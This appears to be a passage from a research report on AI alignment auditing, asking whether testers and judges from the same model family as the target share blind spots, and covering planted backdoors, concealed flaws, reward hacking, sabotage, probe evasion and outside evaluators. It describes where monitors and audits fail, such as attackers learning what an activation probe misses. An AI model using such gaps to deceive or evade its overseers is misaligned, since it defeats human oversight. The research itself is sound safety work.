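No published experiment appears to have had testers from several model families search for the same planted failures in targets from each of those families. Some come close, such as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which compared several pairs of tester and target, with 20 conversations per pair. Testers based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 gave very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complies with harmful requests. Neither comes from DeepSeek, so testers can differ greatly even when none is related to the target. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so the study can't establish which estimate was closer to the truth.

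*Gym-Anything* (2026) compared audits of software environments built by an AI agent, using either the same model or a different one as the auditor. In one of three cases, both found the main defect, a missing data-loading step, and the different model also found three problems that the builder's model missed, including a wrong file path. This is what the shared-blind-spot argument predicts, but three cases are only anecdotal evidence, and the auditors were looking for faults in files, not in a model's conduct.

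In the closest experiment with planted failures, a related model worked better than an unrelated one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. The method trains a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on harmless text. Inputs on which the two still differ may contain the trigger. When the suspect was a Qwen model, a Llama reference detected the planted triggers, but the signal was substantially weaker than with a reference from the Qwen family. As with the trait vectors that Blank and colleagues tested, the related model's advantage depends on access to internal activations.

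To settle the question, researchers would plant the same failures in models from several families and have testers from every family search all of them. Suppose there are two families, and these are the shares of planted failures that each tester misses:

| | Targets from family A | Targets from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester from family A | 40% | 30% |
| Tester from family B | 45% | 50% |

Related pairs miss 45% of the planted failures on average, and unrelated pairs miss 37.5%. Each tester and each family of targets appears once in each average, so differences in skill and difficulty cancel, as long as they simply add up. The 7.5-point difference is the effect of being related. A's developer would not see this effect if it compared the two testers only on its own models, where A's tester misses 40% and the other misses 45%. It would conclude that its own tester is better and that being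 related does no harm. A's tester does better on A's models only because it is more skilled. An unrelated tester with the same skill would miss 32.5%.

The cancellation fails if one tester finds almost everything or almost nothing, so the testers should start with similar ability. Researchers could match them on targets from another family, unrelated to any of the testers. People, or a model from outside all the families, should write the training data for the planted failures. If a model from one of the families wrote it, testers from that family would be related to every target.

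The experiment would be feasible. With three families of testers, three of targets, fourteen behaviours and sixteen searches per combination, it needs 2,016 searches, about a sixth as many as *AuditBench* ran. That project also trained Qwen 3 14B versions of its targets on the same data, so two families of targets already exist, though Claude could not serve as an outsider for them. If every search were independent, the experiment could detect a difference of 7.5 points. But repeated searches of one target are not independent, and relatedness may matter for only some behaviours, so adding behaviours would help more than adding repetitions.

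In this design, the tester would still not have the planted flaw. Researchers could address this by repeating with testers the experiment suggested earlier for judges, comparing a copy that has the target's flaw with one that doesn't. If the flaw is deference to users and only the deferential tester misses it in the target, the shared flaw causes the miss, and having the same developer matters only to the extent that it makes a shared flaw likely.

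The results would also replace the 90% that Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume. Let β be the share of the target's faults that have a cause in common with the tester's misses, and U the miss rate of an equally skilled unrelated tester. Their model implies that a related tester misses

R = β + (1 − β) × U

so that β = (R − U) / (1 − U). With β at 0.9, a related tester would miss at least 90% of the target's faults. In the two-family example, β is (0.45 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.12. The red-teaming agent that found seven of ten behaviours in its relatives could hardly have done so if β were 0.9 for planted failures. But planting gives a failure a cause that the tester doesn't share, so that result doesn't refute the assumption for inherited ones.

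### How far planted failures resemble natural ones

Even a well-run crossed experiment would only cover failures that somebody had already thought of, so a tester that finds all of them may still miss an unknown kind. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argues for improving auditing methods by measuring them against numerical scores. Richard Ngo objected in a reply that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with old ones. Scores on planted failures do help a developer choose between two tools, but Ngo's objection applies more strongly when the developer wants to know whether its list of possible failures is complete.

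Planted failures may also be too easy to find. *AuditBench* acknowledges that its targets received narrow additional training, which changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that developed gradually over the whole of training could be spread more widely. However, researchers can make planted failures harder to find by training the target to conceal them, and current testers' low success rates on the hardest targets show that this works.

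A tester may learn to exploit the way failures were planted instead of learning to find failures. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of searches on targets trained on documents, probably because it resembles that training. It brought only modest gains on targets trained on conversations, and hardly any once those targets had been penalised for confessing. A developer that had tested only the document-trained models would have greatly overestimated its tool. Planting can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of the benchmark, an error in the training data made some targets write the user's next message after their own. The researchers found this in a fifth of the transcripts they sampled and retrained the affected models.

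Some models rarely show the failure planted in them. Before using 13 of the benchmark's models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each one showed its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. A tester that found five of those seven and none of the other six would score 38%, although it had found 71% of the behaviours that were clearly present. The threshold is strict, since a dangerous behaviour can matter even if it appears in one reply in a hundred, but a benchmark should report how often each behaviour occurs.

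The opposite error is also possible, because the Llama model had quirks of its own before any were planted, and a tester would have got no credit for reporting one of those.

Developers could rely less on planted failures by collecting natural ones. When a fault surfaces after release, as the unchecked reports from helper agents did with Opus 5, the developer can give that model to several testers that know nothing about the fault and count how many find it. The collection would grow slowly and lean towards faults that users notice. But because nobody designed these failures, testers couldn't do well by recognising how developers plant them.

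## What kind of independence would make a search informative

Researchers can use planted and natural failures to measure how often a tester misses known flaws. A developer with a new model has to assume that the same miss rate applies to unknown flaws. This assumption is safe only if whatever caused a failure in the target does not also make the tester more likely to miss it.

Suppose a target flatters its users because the people who rated its answers during post-training preferred agreement. A tester trained on the same people's ratings may treat flattery as ordinary politeness, so the ratings would cause both the flattery and the tester's failure to report it. The same tester may be good at catching the target's invented citations, if the target picked up that habit in a way the tester did not. It therefore makes little sense to call a tester independent of a target in general, since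 it can be independent for one kind of failure and not for another.

The condition requires less than full independence. A failure that appears only after a hundred messages is hard for any tester to find, and a developer can account for that by measuring the tester on planted failures that are equally hard to reach. The tester and target can also have much in common, as long as what they share doesn't hide failures. In the covariance formula, this means that shared lineage should not add to the covariance between the target's failures and the tester's misses. A tester that is strongest where the target is weakest has a negative covariance and does better than an independent one.

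### How much a clean search can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a clean search is worth from two rates. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it elicits harm from a safe one. After n independent clean runs, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

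Suppose a search elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of safe ones (q₀ = 0.1). One clean run then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, and two independent clean runs divide them by 81. If the search also elicits harm from 90% of safe models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean run leaves the odds unchanged. An attacker's success rate measures only q₁, so it is a poor guide to what its failures mean.

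As in the earlier clean-search calculation, a shared blind spot limits what repeated searches can add. If half of all unsafe models have their failure in that blind spot, clean runs can at most halve the odds that a model is unsafe, however many there are.

But an unrelated tester doesn't make a small search adequate. Kaur considers a fixed set of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and asks whether a model does harm on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If none of the 520 prompts produces harm, the odds of the higher rate fall by only 23%. Even 100,000 prompts without harm can't halve those odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of it.

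Kaur points out that evidence from several testers does not accumulate if the target recognises tests and follows the same policy in all of them.

### Ways to separate the tester from the target

Most proposals for independence would change the model that does the testing. The experiments described so far give a rough idea of how much each change helps.

| What differs between tester and target | What the evidence suggests it buys |
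|---|---|
| Only the conversation (a fresh copy of the target) | The copy is more willing to correct errors it can recognise, but has the same misconceptions. |
| Weights | On rough numerical estimates, the correlation between errors fell from 0.91 for two answers by one model to 0.59 for two models. Leaving the family brought no further detectable gain. |
| Base model | Cognitive biases followed the base model more than the instruction data. Hidden preferences passed on much more weakly between different bases. |
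| Training text | Sharing the text alone passed on few hidden preferences. Sharing both text and starting weights passed on many more. |
| Post-training | Instruction tuning made models from different companies more alike, so a different base with similar post-training may gain little. |
| Developer | Strong models shared 2 points fewer wrong answers on one leaderboard, and 14 points fewer on another when the architecture also differed. Judges from outside the family gave 3 to 8 points less support to its answers. |

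The largest gain seems to come from using a tester that isn't a copy of the target, and each further step toward independence brings less. But these figures describe exam answers, estimates, preferences and comparisons of text. None of them measures how often a tester misses misconduct, where post-training could matter much more than it does for chemistry questions.

Changing the model also leaves the scenarios, and their gaps, unchanged. New hypotheses have to come from somewhere else, and real use is the best-documented source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff observed failures that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. An unrelated tester working from the old tests might well have missed them too.

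Staff are another source of information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that outside researchers should interview a company's employees because "they help you find your blind spots."

If the company that decides how a model should behave also writes the judge's list of faults, behaviour the company considers acceptable will not count as a failure, whichever model does the judging. An outside body can write its own list. The Opus 5 audit had no published score for overconfidence, and an unrelated judge given the same list would have had nowhere to record it.

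Changing the method of inspection has the best evidence. In the railway signalling study, people who read the code and people who ran it missed different faults, and a pair with one of each missed fewer than a pair of either kind. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by the Australian research institute Gradient Institute on the risks of using many similar AI agents, recommends that checks on AI systems also mix methods, combining human review, rule-based checks and model judges that have "meaningfully different training lineages". People are not a neutral standard either, as Knight and Leveson's remarks on test data suggest, but a person and a language model probably share fewer causes of error than two language models do.

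### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

A program can check whether an agent sent a secret code to an outside address or deleted a file. Because it doesn't judge whether conduct is acceptable, it can't share the target's misjudgments and the target's excuses don't affect its result, but it can still miss other failures.

Many automated attack tools detect success by searching the target's reply for certain words. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a harness that recorded many attacks on one system as successful, but most of the replies were proper refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, the pattern-matching scorers that come with most such tools flag about 90% of genuine successes, but also about 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a scorer would flag 45 of them and 285 harmless replies, so only about one flag in seven would be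 correct.

False alarms take up readers' time but don't hide failures. The five successes that the scorer misses are more worrying, as are the failures that no rule covers. Still, a word search misses a failure because of how the target phrased its reply, while a related judge might miss it because the conduct seems normal. These causes have little to do with each other, so a program and a judge together should miss much less than two judges from one family, if a person reads whatever either one flags.

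The advantage shrinks if a model writes the checking program, because the program could contain the same misunderstanding that caused the target's failure. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, even tools from different companies produced programs with the same mistake.

A developer can also avoid relying on what the target writes by inspecting its internal activations, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one property in them. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), language models tried to fool a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that was meant to flag high-stakes situations. GPT-5 succeeded in about half of its attempts to write something the probe would miss. Attackers did much worse before they had seen the results of earlier attempts, when some failed every time. A target under audit doesn't normally see a probe's results, so these rates probably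 overstate what a probe would miss in ordinary use, but they show that an attacker can learn what this probe misses.

Someone also has to choose the property a probe detects and supply its training examples. If a model from the target's family labels those examples, the probe learns that model's judgments of what counts as a failure. For methods that compare activations, a related model may work better than an unrelated one, as the Llama and Qwen backdoor experiment suggested.

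### Skill against difference

An unrelated tester is often weaker. Suppose a related tester catches 90% of failures outside a shared blind spot, but half of the target's failures lie inside it. An unrelated tester catches 50% of failures both inside and outside the blind spot. The developer can run two searches.

| Two searches | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| Related tester twice | 49.5% |
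| Unrelated tester twice | 50% to 75% |
| One search by each | 72.5% |

Two runs of the related tester catch 99% of the half it can see and none of the rest. One run of each tester catches 95% of the visible half, because both miss a failure there only 5% of the time, and 50% of the blind spot. Two runs of the unrelated tester catch 75% of all failures if its misses are random, slightly more than one run of each. If it always misses the same half of the failures, a second run adds nothing. One run of each catches 72.5% in either case, as long as the unrelated tester's misses are spread evenly over the visible half and the blind spot.

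A weak second tester can add more than a rerun if it is unrelated to the first. In this example, an unrelated tester that caught only 10% of failures would bring the total caught to 50.5%, compared with 49.5% for a rerun.

A developer who doesn't know how large the blind spot is risks missing more failures by running the related tester twice than by using the mixture. With no blind spot, two runs of the related tester would catch 99% of failures and the mixture 95%. With half of the failures in a blind spot, the mixture would catch 23 percentage points more. The two choices would catch the same share if the blind spot held about 7% of the failures.

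Real data on this trade-off come from checking written work rather than auditing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, over 900 sessions in all.

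One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh sessions of Claude. When Claude wrote both reviews, 52% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models wrote them. A fresh session by itself helped little. Claude's score, which combines errors found with false alarms avoided, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference well within chance.

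However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. Song concludes that the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one. The lightweight Gemini model scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model did not make up for using a weaker one, at least when it reviewed alone. The errors were also planted, and Claude may never have made them itself. The gain from mixing therefore shows that the models have different strengths, which is useful in an audit, but it doesn't measure the penalty for a shared cause. Song, the sole author, excluded one set of Claude's reviews after checking the records and finding that it might not have been genuine output.

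### Estimating what nobody found

Two testers also give a developer a way to estimate how many failures remain. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, tag them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch presumably took about half of the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large programs. With n₁ finds by one tester, n₂ by the other and n₁₂ by both,

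total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose one tester finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both sets. The second tester found half of the first tester's failures, so its 30 are probably about half of all the failures, and the total is about 60. Together the two testers found 50 different failures, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low if the testers share a blind spot. If the target has 40 more failures that neither tester can find, all three counts stay the same. The formula still gives 10 remaining failures, although there are 50. Failures that are easy for both testers also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap. Testers with different strengths overlap less and make the estimate too high, which is the safer mistake.

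Suppose the two testers from the last example search a target with 200 failures, 100 of them in the related tester's blind spot. Two runs by the related tester find 90 failures each, and on average 81 are the same. The formula gives a total of 100. Since the two runs have found 99 different failures, the developer would conclude that one is left, when 101 are. If the unrelated tester does the second search instead, it finds 100 failures, 45 of which the related tester also found, and the formula gives 90 × 100 / 45 = 200. This estimate is right even though the related tester is blind to half of the failures, because it's enough for the other tester to be equally likely to find any of them. A mediocre tester with no particular gaps can therefore be the best choice for estimating how many failures a stronger one misses.

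After many searches, a developer can use a formula that Chao published in 1984 to estimate the minimum number of kinds of failure not yet found. If f₁ kinds turned up exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, that minimum is about f₁² / (2 × f₂). Twelve kinds seen once and nine seen twice would suggest that at least eight remain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this approach to a search over prompts, warns that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same sampling process could still draw. An estimate from many runs of one tester would therefore leave out the failures in that tester's blind spot.

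Someone also has to decide when two finds are the same failure. The estimate is unstable when counts are small. If one tester finds three severe failures and the other finds two, the estimated total is six if they have one in common and three if they have two in common. If neither finds any, there is no estimate, so a developer would have to work from milder failures and assume that severe ones behave the same way.

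*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) observes that knowing which defects two inspectors both found should give more precise estimates than knowing only each inspector's total. Petri's headline comparisons average scores over all testers and judges, which discards this information. Publishing which tester elicited which failure would take a developer very little effort.

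### Testing by other organisations

A developer can also let someone else search its models for failures. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic used its automated auditing agents to look for reward hacking and whistleblowing, and later said that the seed instructions published with Petri approximately recreate the results. A rival brings its own scenarios, testers and idea of a failure, so the exercise changed several of the things discussed above at once. To learn how much this helped, the companies would have to compare each failure the rival found with the ones they had found themselves.

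Government institutes have tested models before release for some time. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given the US AI Safety Institute early versions of its o3 model to test for cyber and biological capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and autonomy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measured o3's general autonomous capabilities and its reward hacking. Most of this work tested what a model can do. Shared blind spots affect such tests less than searches for misconduct, because it is usually clearer whether the model succeeded.

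The institutes also test models for misconduct, partly with a developer's tools. AISI used an early version of Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says that Petri became a major part of how the institute tests whether models would sabotage AI research. When Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, it said the move would keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. The transfer changes who controls the software, but does not by itself change the scenarios, the scoring or the choice of testers.

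For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks of misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. An evaluator with this access can take a hypothesis about one company's model and test it on another's, which no company can easily do in its own audit.

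Outsiders still depend on the developer for evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report relied partly on unpublished material, written answers and staff interviews from Anthropic. Such a reviewer can find a mistake in the developer's reasoning, but both may miss a failure that appears in none of the material. Developers have also controlled what evaluators publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

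### The commitments of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies, and on 29 September both signed a White House accord that includes independent outside auditors. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had already named the consultancy as Anthropic's first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models, safeguards and alignment, and Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for access, reporting or funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

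In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

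OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will have six people there for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
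- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse activations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These assignments cover several kinds of separation. METR will contribute new hypotheses, Goodfire another method of inspection, and Transluce will assess whether the tests are any good. But the access is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it may not publish results on internal-only models. Von Arx complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to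 speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

The restrictions on interviews matter most for shared blind spots, because employees know about odd behaviour that no test has captured. A ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps the public from learning whether Transluce found any failures, though Transluce can still find them.

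### Which models the outsiders use

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This protects an evaluator's willingness to report a failure but doesn't address whether it can detect one. An organisation could meet Anthropic's definition and still audit a Claude model with Claude as tester and judge. If it found no failures, that result would have the same weakness as a clean result from Anthropic's own search.

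Testers could easily be related to their target by default. The instructions for *Inspect Petri*, which Meridian Labs develops with AISI's red team, include a sample audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as tester, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as target. The tester and judge there come from a different developer than the target, but anyone who copies the commands and changes only the target to a Claude model has a related tester and judge. Two organisations that both run Petri on one model would also share its 170 or so standard seeds and its 38 scoring dimensions, so their agreement would count for less than agreement between two separate searches.

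Evaluators who work inside a company may have less choice of testing models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will receive "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, but OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure. Transluce doesn't specify in its announcement which models will write its scenarios or judge its transcripts. It promises to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and that report could also list the models used in each role. An evaluator choosing an unrelated tester would also need to know which other models' outputs went into the target's training, which only the developer can disclose.

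### What related testers are good for

If a developer could afford only one tester and wanted the longest list of faults to repair, a related model would often be the right choice. A developer's own recent models are cheap to run, among the few systems as capable as the target, and available without the refusal training that makes a rival's model decline to act out a dangerous scenario. They have also found many real failures. GPT-Red broke every earlier model in the series it came from, and Anthropic's auditor provoked sabotage from all three saboteurs built on a Claude model.

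A failure that a related tester finds is as valid as any other, because people can reproduce and check it. In Kaur's terms, a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, but failing to find a rare output is almost no evidence that the model can't. A shared lineage between the tester and the model affects only claims that the model can't produce an output.

The dispute is therefore over what to conclude when a search finds no failures. Defenders can point out that nobody has run the crossed experiment, that the measured effects of family are small, and that the known failures of Opus 5's audit had other causes. A developer may reasonably conclude that its shared blind spot is small. But in the example above, a blind spot containing 7% of the failures was enough to make an unrelated second search the better choice, and no study of misconduct has been precise enough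 to rule out one of that size. This uncertainty matters little while the developer is still finding and repairing faults, but it matters a good deal for a claim like the one in Anthropic's August risk report, that severe, undiscovered misalignment is unlikely, to the extent that the claim rests on its own models not finding failures.
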